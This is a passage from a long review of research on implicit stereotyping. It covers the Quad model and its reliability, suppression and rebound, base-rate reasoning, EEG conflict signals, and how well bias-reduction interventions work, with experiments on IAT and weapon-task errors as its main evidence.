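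The diagnosis depends entirely on a difference of 1.8 percentage points, which is about one error in an IAT with 60 congruent trials. Even if D and G were known exactly, an experimenter would need roughly 3,000 congruent trials from each participant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many trials is impractical, so researchers usually pool errors across a group of participants.

### Testing what the four numbers measure

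A model can match people's errors without describing how they think, so Conrey and colleagues tested whether each of its estimates responds to what should affect it. Seventeen students took an ordinary IAT pairing Black and White names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Another 30 took the same test but had to answer within a 450-millisecond window that opened 225 milliseconds after each item appeared. With the time limit, errors rose from 6% to 14%, the estimate for detection fell from 0.89 to 0.78, and the estimate for overcoming bias on names fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Conrey and colleagues assumed equal activation in both groups, and letting it differ did not significantly improve the fit.

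This agrees with Payne's finding that a deadline weakens control without changing the automatic part. But with so few participants, the test could easily have missed a change in activation. The result does support interpreting OB as a form of controlled processing, since people need time for it.

In another experiment, one group of students saw three times as many pleasant words as unpleasant ones, and a second group saw the reverse. As expected, the first group guessed the "pleasant" key more often than the second. In a third experiment, with 42 students, those with higher estimates of activation had higher IAT scores, and those who were better at overcoming bias on names had lower scores.

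Conrey and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2003), in which 127 students did the weapon task. Some of them expected to discuss their answers with the others in the room afterwards, which made their answers more stereotypical. Lambert and colleagues had used process dissociation and concluded that an audience impairs control without strengthening the automatic bias. Using the Quad model, Conrey and colleagues also found lower detection in public (0.55, compared with 0.63 in private), but they attributed part of the effect to stronger activation when the faces were male.

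The data in the same analysis provide little information about override. The estimate for overcoming bias was 0 in private and 1 in public, but even this difference, the largest possible, was not statistically significant, because activation was so low that the students had a bias to overcome on very few trials. Process dissociation also fitted these data well with fewer unknowns, so the Quad model's good fit is no reason to prefer its explanation.

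### Motivation, age and alcohol

Some people want to be unprejudiced because it matters to them (an internal motive), others because they fear disapproval (an external motive), and many for both reasons. Earlier studies had found the least bias on implicit measures in people with a strong internal motive and a weak external one. Gonsalkorale, Sherman and Allen (2011), in *Accounting for Successful Control of Implicit Racial Bias*, used the Quad model to find out why. They first analysed the errors 45 women had made on the weapon task in a study by Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones (2008).

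| | Internal motive only | Both motives | Weak internal motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools mistaken for guns after Black faces | 21% | 26% | 44% |
| Detection | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Black–gun activation | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The women with only an internal motive were best at detecting the right answer. Both groups with a strong internal motive also had less activation of the link between Black people and guns than the third group. According to the equation, the third group's error rate would have fallen from 44% to 26% if only its detection had matched that of the women with only an internal motive, and to 39% if only its activation had matched theirs.

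So most of the gap came from how well the women told tools from guns, and part of this may have nothing to do with race. In a separate study by Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones, people with a weak internal motive also did worse than the other two groups on a task that required reporting the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows. They may be less attentive or less keen to do well. The two groups with a strong internal motive did equally well on the arrow task, which suggests that the difference between them in telling tools from guns does not reflect a general ability.

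The first study had too few kinds of trial to estimate detection and overcoming bias separately for each group. A second study used an IAT with more kinds of trial, in which 72 students sorted Black and White faces and pleasant and unpleasant words. Students with only an internal motive again had the best detection, at 0.93 compared with 0.87 and 0.86. They also had less activation than students with a weak internal motive (0.05 compared with 0.11 for Black–unpleasant, and 0.07 compared with 0.15 for White–pleasant). The groups did not differ significantly in overcoming bias. This IAT measures prejudice, so only the first study is about a stereotype.

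These people do not seem to resemble Daniel, but they may not all resemble Ruth either. Gonsalkorale and colleagues acknowledge that AC would be equally low whether an association was missing or was inhibited before it became active, as apparently happened in the committed men in Konstanz. The Quad model can in principle separate override from the other two routes to a fair response, but it cannot separate prevention from removal.

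Even the finding of lower activation depends on the choice of model. When Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones analysed the weapon task with process dissociation, they found no significant difference between the groups in A, the estimate of automatic bias. Both models fit the data. Gonsalkorale and colleagues explain that A influences the response only when control fails, while in the Quad model an activated association (measured by AC) can also determine the response when the participant knows the right answer. They do not consider AC the better measure.

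An IAT score alone doesn't show whether age groups differ in their associations or in how well they overcome them. As mentioned earlier, weaker regulation accounts for older people's higher racial bias on the IAT. On an IAT about age, older and younger adults favour the young about equally. *Implicit Attitudes Reflect Associative, Non-associative, and Non-attitudinal Processes* (Calanchini and Sherman, 2013) attributes this to two differences that cancel out. Older people associate old age with unpleasant things less strongly than younger people do, but they are also worse at overcoming the association during the test.

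Other differences in scores come from different processes. According to Calanchini and Sherman, Black participants show less bias against Black people than White participants do, and only a difference in associations explains this. When participants saw members of another group in pleasant surroundings, their bias fell because they became better at overcoming it. In one training programme, both activation and detection changed.

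Estimates from these tasks are also somewhat related to behaviour outside them. In an Australian study that Calanchini and Sherman describe, White non-Muslims talked to a Muslim research assistant and then did a task that measured bias against Muslims. The assistant liked participants with strong negative associations better if they were good at overcoming them. This ability made no difference among participants with weak associations, as one would expect if they had little to overcome.

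If people with an internal motive were fair only because of effortful override, alcohol should make them less fair. Gonsalkorale and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlauch and colleagues (2009) in which people did a stereotyping task while drunk. Those with an internal but not an external motive still made fewer race-biased errors than the others. In the process dissociation analysis, they had better control (C) but did not differ in A. Their control may have become so practised that it needs little effort, or they may mostly have been better at identifying the objects. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because C includes both.

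### How stable the estimates are

If a lasting association produces AC, a person who takes the same test twice should get similar AC values. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes...*, examined six datasets totalling 2,036 people who had taken a Black–White IAT twice. Some took both tests in one online session, and others took them up to two years apart.

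Elder and colleagues compared each person's estimates from two occasions and also tested how precisely one session can measure each number. For this second test, known as parameter recovery, they used real participants' estimates to generate artificial answers by computer, then estimated the numbers again from those answers. If a test contains enough information, the new estimates should closely match the originals. The researchers counted .40 as fair agreement between occasions and .70 as acceptable recovery.

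| | Agreement between two occasions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *Quad model* | | |
| Detection | .52 | .87 |
| Activation, White–good | .32 | .59 |
| Activation, Black–bad | .10 | .59 |
| Overcoming bias | .16 | .26 |
| Guessing | .01 | .17 |
| *Process dissociation* | | |
| C (four estimates) | .44 to .49 | .80 to .82 |
| A (two estimates) | .23 | .46 to .49 |

People who are good at finding the right answer on one occasion tend to be good at it on the next. The estimates of association are much less stable. This may be because the associations that become active change between occasions, as Kunda and Spencer would expect, or because the test measures a stable association badly.

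The largest dataset, with 1,240 people, favours the first explanation. Its activation estimates were recovered well (.78 to .83), but agreement between two tests in the same online session was only .10 to .14. Elder and colleagues think this suggests that activation varies from moment to moment, though they don't consider the question settled. A low AC on one occasion is therefore poor evidence that someone's stored association is weak.

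The estimate for overcoming bias, which should identify someone like Daniel, was among the worst on both tests. This casts doubt on the idea that it reflects a lasting skill, since other kinds of mental control are fairly stable. The estimate probably did poorly because it rests on very few trials. If an association is active on 10% of 60 incongruent trials and the participant detects the right answer on 90% of those, only about five trials provide any information about whether the participant can overcome it. Elder and colleagues advise against using the estimate to judge individuals, but leave open whether averages for large groups are valid.

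### Objections to the model's assumptions

All these estimates also depend on how the tree's branches are arranged. In the now-standard version of the Quad model, people can overcome an association when they sort a face but not when they sort a word. The reasoning is that a White face may bring pleasant things to mind, while a pleasant word need not bring White people to mind. If an association becomes active on an incongruent word trial, it always determines the response. In the original model, by Conrey and colleagues, people could overcome bias on both kinds of trial.

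*An Empirical Validation of the Quadruple Process Model of Implicit Attitudes* (Calanchini, Sherman and colleagues, 2017) compared the standard version of the model with two alternatives. In one, the association affects answers on word trials only when detection fails. In the other, people can overcome bias on both face and word trials. For each of three IATs, the researchers drew ten random samples of 500 visitors to a public website and fitted all three versions to the same answers.

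On the racial IAT, the estimated White–pleasant activation was 0.08 in the standard version of the model, 0.32 in the first alternative and 0.17 in the second. The standard version fitted these data much better, which is a good reason to prefer it. But because the same answers gave estimates that differed fourfold, an AC of 0.08 should not be read literally as "active on 8% of occasions". Comparisons between groups are safer, provided the same version is appropriate for both.

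Of the three IATs, only the one that linked men with careers and women with families was about a stereotype. The standard version of the model again fitted best, with an estimate of 0.96 for overcoming bias. The version that also allows people to overcome bias on words gave an estimate of 0.04, but its standard error of 0.85 makes it almost uninformative. On an IAT about gay and straight people, the two versions fitted equally well, and both estimated overcoming bias at zero.

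The model also assumes that people detect the right answer equally well whether or not the association is active, although Conrey and colleagues suggest that someone afraid of snakes may be better at telling a snake from a stick. It leaves out response speed, so a participant who hesitates for a second before pressing "tool" counts the same as one who presses it at once. It applies only to tasks in which every answer is right or wrong. It therefore cannot be fitted to Ruth and Daniel's ratings of the 63-year-old applicant's ability to learn, because there is no correct rating.

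## What happens when people think longer or try not to stereotype

Researchers use the models of errors to infer control from answers in fast sorting tasks, but they can also manipulate control directly. Some tell people not to stereotype. Others give people longer to think, or ask for one answer immediately and another after reflection. If most fair people resemble Daniel, extra time should often turn a stereotyped answer into a fair one.

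### Trying not to think of the stereotype

In *Out of Mind but Back in Sight* (1994), Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues showed students a photograph of a skinhead and gave them five minutes to describe a typical day in his life. They asked half the students to avoid thinking about him in a stereotypical way, and these students wrote less stereotyped descriptions than the others. Everyone then described a second skinhead, this time with no instruction to avoid stereotypes. The students who had earlier avoided the stereotype wrote more stereotyped descriptions than the others, an effect psychologists call a *rebound*.

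Macrae and colleagues found rebound on two other measures. In one experiment, students expected to meet the skinhead from the photograph, whose belongings lay on a chair. Those who had suppressed the stereotype sat further from that chair than the others. In another, students who had suppressed it were quicker to recognise words connected with the stereotype. This suggests the stereotype was more active than if they had never tried to avoid it.

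The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. A person who wants to avoid a thought looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. They also keep checking whether the unwanted thought has come back, which takes little effort but keeps the thought easy to retrieve. When they stop trying to avoid the thought, it comes to mind more readily than before.

Later studies did not always find a rebound. Monteith and colleagues argue that rebound depends on how prejudiced people are, and on whether they are trying to keep the stereotype from becoming active or only from affecting their judgement. Students may also have had little practice at avoiding stereotypes of skinheads, since few people think it wrong to hold them. When Monteith, Spicer and Tooman (1998) asked people to avoid stereotypes of gay men, those low in prejudice showed no rebound. Like the less prejudiced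 students in Devine's third study, they may have had other beliefs ready to think about instead.

Kennedy (2009), in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, reports positive as well as negative rebound effects. In memory research, suppression can also have the opposite of a rebound effect. *Reconsidering unconscious persistence* describes an experiment in which people who had practised keeping particular words out of mind later found it harder to solve puzzles with those words as solutions. But they had only recently learned to associate the words with their cues, whereas most people have known common stereotypes since childhood.

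### Stereotypes against numbers

Researchers study corrections like Daniel's by giving people problems that present a stereotype together with better evidence. In a typical problem, a group consists of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and a person picked at random from the group is strong. Is that person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer?

The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but the *base rates* (the numbers in each group) make "engineer" more likely. Suppose all five boxers are strong but only one engineer in ten is. There would then be about 100 strong engineers, so the chance that the person is an engineer is still 95%.

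A "correct" answer to these problems is consistent with the numbers, but it isn't necessarily fair. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* points out that base rates can also support a stereotype. More doctors are men than women, so someone who relied on base rates alone, given a man and a woman, would guess that the man is the doctor. The engineer problem tests only whether people can set a stereotype aside when they have better evidence.

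According to a popular theory, people first think of the stereotypical answer, and slow, effortful thinking then sometimes corrects it. Earlier studies seemed to support this, because correct answers took longer and became rarer under time pressure. But *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) points out that someone who takes longer to reach the right answer may not have thought of the wrong one first.

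They tested the order directly with the *two-response method*. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. In some of the four experiments, they had to give the first answer within three seconds, about the time other people needed just to read the problem and click on something. In some, they also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they answered. The researchers also used syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. Some had a conclusion that was believable but didn't follow from the premises, or one that was unbelievable but did follow.

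| First answer | Final answer | Stereotype against base rates | Belief against logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When the final answer was correct, the first answer had already been correct in 74.8% of cases for the base-rate problems and 87.6% for the syllogisms. People who began with the stereotypical answer changed to the correct one only about 15% of the time. Unlimited time to reflect raised accuracy on the base-rate problems slightly, from 33% to 40%.

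Lucky guesses cannot explain the correct first answers. When the numbers and the stereotype favoured the same answer, participants chose it first in about 93% of trials, so they were not clicking at random. They were also consistent from one problem to the next. If correct first answers had required effortful thought, memorising the dots should have made them rarer, but it did not.

Bago and De Neys conclude that a problem can evoke two intuitions at once. A person sees without working anything out that 995 is far more than 5, and also associates strength with boxers. The stronger intuition determines the first answer. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that people differ in which intuition is stronger. They asked 224 people to judge such problems either by the stereotype or by the statistics. Among people with high cognitive capacity, the statistics interfered with judgements by the stereotype,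 while among people with low capacity, the stereotype interfered more with judgements by the statistics. A strict deadline did not change this pattern.

A correct first answer does not show that the stereotype was inactive. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, the word "strong" appeared two seconds before the numbers. That gave a stereotype plenty of time to become active, since 200 milliseconds was enough in the Konstanz experiments. Three seconds is also long by the standards of priming research, and some participants may have quickly corrected themselves before they clicked.

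The order may also have made correct answers more common. *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* cites evidence that people give base rates more weight when they come after the stereotype. The study itself found that encouraging people to deliberate makes them use base rates more.

*Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) also found a larger role for reflection. It used the same kind of problem, with both a deadline and a memory task for the first answer. Before any training, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 59.6% between the first and final answers in one group, and from 27.0% to 53.5% in the other. At most about two thirds of the correct final answers in the first group, and about half in the second, can have been correct from the start, so the figure of 74.8% does not hold in general.

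The second group then received a short explanation of why the numbers mattered, repeated over three practice problems. Afterwards, 75.3% of their *first* answers were correct. According to the explanation, the description would favour the stereotypical answer if there were no numbers, so the training did not dispute the stereotype. People had apparently learned to use the numbers quickly and without the effort this correction had once taken.

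### Does resisting a belief make it harder to retrieve?

The two-response method shows which answer came first, but not what happened to the stereotype when someone rejected it. De Neys and Franssens (2009) looked for traces of the rejected stereotype afterwards, reasoning that if people push a belief out of mind to answer correctly, it should be harder to retrieve for a short while.

Damnjanović and Ilić (2022), in *Belief Inhibition during Thinking*, describe the procedure, in which participants judged whether the conclusion of a syllogism followed and then decided whether each of 24 strings of letters was a word. Six were words from the syllogism or close to it in meaning, six were unrelated words and twelve were not words. Participants took longer to recognise the related words after syllogisms in which belief and logic conflicted than after syllogisms without a conflict. There was no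 such difference for the unrelated words. De Neys and Franssens found a similar slowdown for words linked to the stereotype in base-rate problems.

Even people who usually gave the wrong answer showed the slowdown. De Neys and Franssens concluded that everyone begins to inhibit the belief, but biased people fail to finish. If so, someone who gives a stereotyped answer may have tried and failed to override the stereotype, and their answer would not reveal the attempt.

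The original experiment used different words after the two kinds of syllogism, so some of the difference might have come from the words. Damnjanović and Ilić repeated it with 145 students in Belgrade, using the same words after both kinds and matching them for length and frequency. Students recognised related words faster than unrelated ones (647 milliseconds compared with 672). But their times for related words differed by only 0.19 milliseconds between syllogisms with and without a conflict. Students who solved both conflicting syllogisms showed no slowdown either.

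This replication tested beliefs about things like oak trees and lemonade, so it is not a direct test of whether people inhibit stereotypes. Each student also solved only two syllogisms in which belief conflicted with logic. The replication still weakens the evidence that people must make the conflicting belief less accessible to answer correctly. Daniel might give a fair rating while the stereotype "slow with computers" remains fully active in his mind.

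Some people may have nothing to inhibit. Damnjanović and Ilić cite a 2015 study by Svedholm-Häkkinen in which less reflective people showed the slowdown but highly reflective people did not. They suggest that good reasoners may never generate the belief-based answer. Those people would resemble Ruth, at least on that problem.

### Conflict signals in the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, can track these events millisecond by millisecond. *Neural Signals for the Detection of Unintentional Race Bias* (Amodio, Harmon-Jones and colleagues, 2004) used EEG to measure the *error-related negativity* (ERN) while people did a version of the weapon identification task. The ERN is a dip in voltage that peaks within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press. Researchers attribute it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region active when two responses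 compete.

The 34 participants made the usual errors. Their error-related negativity (ERN), a brain response to mistakes, was larger when race bias could explain the error, as when someone mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a Black face. The response came too quickly for participants to have thought the error over. Amodio and colleagues interpret the ERN as part of a system that continuously monitors for conflict and can signal the need for control. Participants with larger ERNs after errors that race bias could explain also showed better control on the task.

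Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones (2008) found that, on trials that required people to resist the stereotype, brain activity associated with monitoring conflict was stronger in those with only an internal motive than in those with both motives. This agrees with the Quad model's higher estimate of detection for the same group. Brancaleone and colleagues (2025) build on the idea that people who value fairness find an unintended biased response unpleasant, and so watch for situations where it could happen again. They propose that a person's bias also varies from moment to moment with their attention to race.

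The ERN comes after the response, and it could be large because the stereotype was strongly active or because the person cared more about that kind of mistake. It is therefore not a direct measure of stereotype activation. It also depends on knowing the right answer, so someone with a very active stereotype who did not recognise the tool might show little or no ERN.

Replication Index's *Prejudice is in the Brain* (2021), a critical commentary, argues that the meaning of brain signals that appear soon after a person sees a face, before any response, is often unclear. Early differences between the signals for Black and White faces are evidence that people notice race quickly, which behavioural studies had already shown. But a person can categorise someone by race without activating a particular stereotype.

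Researchers have found similar signs of conflict in the base-rate problems. In *Fast and slow thinking* (2018), Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded EEG signals that differed early on depending on whether the numbers opposed the stereotype or agreed with it. In *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), students who gave the stereotypical answer were less confident when the numbers opposed it. They seem to have registered the conflict without acting on it.

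However, *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) found that people also slowed down and lost confidence when the base rates that conflicted with the stereotype were irrelevant to the question. Slower answers and lower confidence therefore indicate that two pieces of information favoured different answers, but not that the person recognised the stereotypical answer as mistaken.

### When more thought leaves the bias or justifies it

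Thinking longer can make people more accurate without making their remaining errors less biased. Suppose an employer has 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants of each sex, and misjudges 20 men and 20 women. Of the 20 men, 15 are unqualified but hired, and 5 are qualified but rejected. For the women, these numbers are reversed, so the employer hires 35 men and 15 women. If careful reading cuts the errors to four for each sex, but three in four still favour men, the employer hires 27 men and 23 women. Discrimination has fallen sharply, although the same share of errors favours men.

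Axt and Lai (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination*, measured accuracy and bias separately. Participants decided which applicants to admit to an academic honour society, based on their qualifications. They also saw an irrelevant photograph of each applicant, showing a more or less attractive face. When participants had to wait four and a half seconds before each decision, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.0%, but the tendency to favour attractive applicants did not change reliably. Instructions to slow down and think hard also raised accuracy without reliably changing this bias.

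By contrast, warning participants not to favour attractive applicants removed the detectable bias but barely changed accuracy. Combining the warning with a delay reduced bias and improved accuracy. Participants evidently used the extra time to study the qualifications, but guarded against the bias only when warned about it.

These results concern bias based on attractiveness, which people may guard against less than bias based on race or sex. Warnings can also backfire, as when drawing attention to race increased automatic bias in the experiment by Payne, Lambert and Jacoby. But participants in that experiment had to answer within a fraction of a second, while those judging applicants could take their time. The warning to people judging applicants also concerned their decisions, whereas Macrae and colleagues had asked students to control their thoughts.

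Deliberation can even preserve a stereotype by supplying reasons for it. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for police chief. The applicant had either formal education or experience on the streets. Participants shifted their criteria to suit the man, rating education as more important when he had it than when he lacked it. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

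More evidence can have a similar effect if it is ambiguous. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) showed people a film about a girl from either a wealthy or a poor neighbourhood. People who saw nothing else gave similar estimates of her ability in both cases. Others also watched the same footage of her answering test questions, some well and some badly, and rated her ability higher if they believed she came from the wealthy neighbourhood.

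Neither study varied how long people thought, so neither proves that longer reflection makes stereotyping worse. Axt and Lai considered whether a delay might increase bias by giving people time to rationalise it, but they found no such increase. The risk is probably greatest when the evidence is mixed and people can choose their own criteria. If Daniel reconsidered the application without wanting to be fair, he could decide that the two programs the woman had taught herself were too simple to count.

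### What override requires

Only a minority of the correct answers in Bago and De Neys's experiments fit the common picture of override, in which a biased first answer gives way to a fair second one. In the rest, participants reached the correct answer before they had much chance to deliberate. The order of presentation means the stereotype was probably already active by then. If so, this was still override, but without the slow, effortful process that Daniel used. A fast, fair answer is therefore poor evidence for prevention, and a slow one does not prove that a biased thought came first.

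Extra time helps when people have information that counters the stereotype, such as base rates they understand or a specific warning about the bias. Without it, they may become more accurate while still favouring the same group, or find better arguments for the answer they already preferred. None of these experiments shows that successfully overriding a stereotype weakens the stored association. The rebound after suppression suggests that trying to avoid a stereotype can make it more accessible, at least for a while.

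## Training studies: can the association itself be changed?

If override leaves the stored association intact, Daniel will have to correct himself with every older applicant. Some researchers have therefore tried to weaken the association itself, by giving people either long practice in responding against a stereotype or a vivid experience that contradicts it. If this worked, the stereotype would come to mind less readily from then on, even when the person was tired or not thinking about fairness.

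### Saying "no" and saying "yes"

Kawakami, Dovidio and colleagues (2000) trained people to reject the stereotype of skinheads. In each of 480 trials, participants saw a photograph of a skinhead with a trait and pressed "NO" if the trait was stereotypical, such as "criminal", or "YES" if it was not. A version of the Stroop task showed automatic activation of the stereotype before the training but not after it.

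The training combined rejecting the stereotype with accepting something that contradicted it, so either exercise could have produced the result. Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues (2008), in *When "Just Say No" is not enough*, gave the two exercises to different people. They measured automatic stereotyping in one experiment and automatic evaluation in another. Activation decreased only in people who had practised affirming counterstereotypes, and it increased in those who had practised negating the stereotype.

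A likely reason is that people have to think of a claim to reject it. Rebound after suppression has a similar explanation. If Daniel tells himself fifty times that older people are not slow with computers, he thinks of "older people" and "slow with computers" together each time, and he may later remember the pairing better than the "not". If he tells himself that older people learn software quickly, he practises linking them with learning quickly instead. Negation may work better when there is an obvious opposite, since people can store "not warm" as "cold" but have no single word for "not a criminal".

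The wording of the rejection may also matter. *Just say no! (and mean it)* (2016) found that training with a simple "No" did not significantly change automatic racial prejudice, whereas people who learned to answer "That's wrong" to prejudiced pairings became less prejudiced on the same measure. So it is uncertain whether a plain "no" does harm, but neither study found evidence that it helps.

Even successful training does not prove that the old association has weakened. It could instead have added a competing link between skinheads and kindness. The stereotype would then come to mind less often but remain in memory, as it apparently did in the committed men in Konstanz.

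People may also resist being trained. *The impact of counterstereotypic training* (Kawakami et al., 2007) reports that untrained participants preferred men to women for a supervisory job. Participants with extensive counterstereotype training showed no such preference, but only if they had done another task first. The researchers' explanation is that participants thought the training was influencing them and used the earlier task to correct for it. This suggests that deliberate correction can also work against a fairer answer.

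### A contest between interventions

Most studies test a single method, so it is hard to tell which methods work best. Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) therefore held a contest, reported in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*. Research teams submitted 17 interventions, most lasting about five minutes, to reduce the preference for White over Black people on the IAT. An eighteenth condition told people how to fake the test. The contest ran over four studies, and teams could improve their interventions between studies. In total, 17,021 non-Black people in the United States took part through a public website.

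The contest used the IAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, which measures prejudice, so the results apply to stereotypes only by analogy.

Eight of the 17 interventions worked. The most effective was a story in which a White man beats the reader and throws them into the boot of his car, and a young Black man rescues them. In the fourth study, IAT scores averaged 0.16 after this story, compared with 0.42 without an intervention. Across all four studies, the story lowered scores by 0.49 standard deviations. Interventions that asked people to take a Black person's perspective or reflect on equality mostly had no effect.

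In several of the successful interventions, researchers also told participants how to think during the test. For example, after people read the story, researchers told them that the next task was supposed to confirm that White meant bad and Black meant good. They may have scored lower partly because they followed this instruction for a few minutes.

A second paper with the main title *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the gains lasted. It tested the eight successful interventions and the faking instructions on 1,021 students at two universities, then on 5,295 students at 17. In the larger study, students took the IAT before the intervention, immediately after it and an average of about two days later. The table combines both studies and shows how far each intervention lowered scores, in standard deviations, compared with no intervention.

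| Intervention | Immediately | At the later session |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Story of the assault and rescue | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| If-then plan to think "good" | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practising the IAT with admired Black and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dodgeball game with Black teammates | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagined Black friends and White enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
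| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pairing faces with words, in a task that also required withholding responses | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Pairing faces with words | 0.15 | 0.01 |

None of the later effects met the researchers' standard for significance. The if-then plan came closest, but Lai and colleagues consider its result a likely false positive because they ran so many tests. The larger study had an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.22, so it could easily have missed a much smaller one. Students who returned sooner showed no more benefit than those who returned later, which suggests most of the effect had faded within about a day.

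The faking instructions lowered scores twice as much as the best genuine intervention, though nobody expected faking to change an association. Scores also fell from 0.58 on the first test to 0.48 at the later session among students who received no intervention, probably because they had become used to the task. Researchers who compared people only with their own earlier scores could mistake this drop for a lasting reduction in bias.

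Few other researchers have looked for lasting change. Lai and colleagues cite a count in which only 22 of 585 experiments followed people beyond a single session. Nine of the 22 found lasting change, seven did not and six had mixed results. The contest shows that the effects of these five-minute interventions did not last, but it leaves open whether longer interventions could have lasting effects.

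### Which processes the interventions changed

In the third paper titled *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Calanchini, Lai and Klauer (2021) applied the Quad model to the errors of 20,475 people from both rounds of the contest. The next table shows some of the immediate effects in standard deviations, with a dash where there was no reliable change.

| Intervention | White–good activation | Black–bad activation | Detection | Overcoming bias |
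|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball game | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.14 | – |
| Assault and rescue story | −0.21 | – | −0.12 | – |
| If-then plan | −0.17 | – | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| Pairing faces with words | – | – | – | +0.24 |
| Faking | +0.17 | +0.37 | +0.22 | – |

Only the dodgeball game, in which Black teammates protected the participant from White opponents who played unfairly, reduced activation of the negative association with Black people. The other interventions that weakened an association weakened the positive one with White people. So a lower IAT score does not necessarily mean that people have a less negative association with the group the intervention was meant to help.

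Repeatedly pairing Black faces with pleasant words and White faces with unpleasant ones made people better at overcoming their existing associations, but did not create the new ones that it should have in theory. Similar training does create associations with things people have never seen before, so Calanchini and colleagues suggest that associations formed over a lifetime may be too strong for a few dozen pairings to change.

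Faking lowered the IAT score but raised both estimates of activation. Participants were told to hurry through the block that paired White with bad, where they presumably made more mistakes. The Quad model counts only errors and can attribute such mistakes to active associations. Its activation estimates therefore depend on how people approach the task, just as IAT scores do.

At the later session, only two of 45 effects on the model's estimates were reliable, about as many as would be expected by chance. The dodgeball game still reduced Black–bad activation, by 0.29 standard deviations, and one of the pairing tasks still reduced detection. Calanchini and colleagues think chance is a less likely explanation because both effects had also appeared immediately after the intervention. The dodgeball result is the contest's only sign of a lasting change in an association, and it needs to be replicated.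 It is compatible with anything from a moderate effect to almost none, and players' overall IAT scores had returned to normal.

Activation could drop reliably even if the association itself had not weakened. People who have just finished the dodgeball game, and were told to remember their helpful teammates, may have "Black" and "good" in mind during the test. That could temporarily keep the older association from becoming active without changing it.

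### If-then plans

An *if-then plan*, or implementation intention, links a particular cue to a particular response. Daniel might decide that if he sees an early date of birth, he will look at what the applicant has learned recently. If he is committed enough to the plan, seeing the date should prompt him to look, without his having to notice that he is being unfair and then decide what to do about it.

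Stewart and Payne (2008) had already used such plans to reduce implicit racial bias, and Mendoza, Gollwitzer and Amodio (2010) had studied goals for overriding it. In the contest, participants first read that most people show a preference for White people on the IAT, then silently committed to thinking "good" whenever they saw a Black face.

In the Quad analysis, the plan mainly improved people's ability to overcome bias. It also reduced White–good activation but left Black–bad activation unchanged, even though the plan was about Black faces. The plan therefore seems to have made bias easier to override without weakening the association it targeted. The estimate for overcoming bias is unreliable for individuals, but this comparison used averages from large groups.

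A plan like this could help Daniel respond fairly when he has no time to correct himself the way he did with the first applicant. But he would have to keep the plan in mind. Students in the contest had little or no benefit left two days after forming their plans.

### Do changes in implicit measures change behaviour?

People usually want to reduce implicit bias because they expect fairer treatment to follow. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, tested this expectation with a *network meta-analysis* of 492 studies and 87,418 participants. This method can compare procedures that no single study tested together. For example, if some studies compare training with no treatment, and others compare giving participants a goal with no treatment, it can estimate how training compares with giving them a goal.

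The studies covered many subjects besides race, including alcohol, food and self-esteem. Most procedures changed implicit measures by less than 0.30 standard deviations, and tests for bias in the research suggested that the published effects might be too large. Procedures that linked concepts, gave people a goal or taxed their mental resources had the largest effects.

Some studies also measured actual or intended behaviour, such as how far people sat from a Black person or how much chocolate they ate. Effects on behaviour were generally trivial. Forscher and colleagues also found that changes in implicit measures did not account for changes in behaviour.

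One possible explanation is that many procedures change how people do the task without changing the association, as faking does. Another is that the association does change but has little influence on the behaviour researchers measured. According to *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial on the research, IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. If so, even a large drop in someone's score would probably change their behaviour only slightly.

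Lai said in a statement from Washington University in St. Louis, carried by Neuroscience News as *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, that the existing studies cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. Most of them tested brief interventions on university students. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that a lower implicit score will make people act more fairly, but it does not show that a lasting change in an association would leave behaviour the same.

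### A property of people or of places?

The scores in the contest may have returned to normal because the associations resist change, or because people went back to surroundings that restored them. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) argue that implicit bias is a property of situations more than of individuals. On this view, if a student mostly sees White people in senior posts and Black people in crime reports, those surroundings will keep bringing the stereotypes to mind even after a five-minute intervention.

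Calanchini and colleagues report that Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalyzed data from the contest's 17 campuses and found that IAT scores were more closely related to campus averages than to individual attitudes. In the larger study, students' scores before the intervention correlated only weakly (.25) with their own scores at the later session.

Replication Index's *Defund implicit bias research* (2020) attributes such low correlations to measurement error, noting that even two similar race IATs taken in the same session correlate at only about .2. Campus averages would look stable even if individual scores varied randomly, because with about 311 students per campus and a standard deviation of 0.4, chance would typically shift an average by only about 0.02. We would therefore expect stable campus averages and unstable individual scores on either account.

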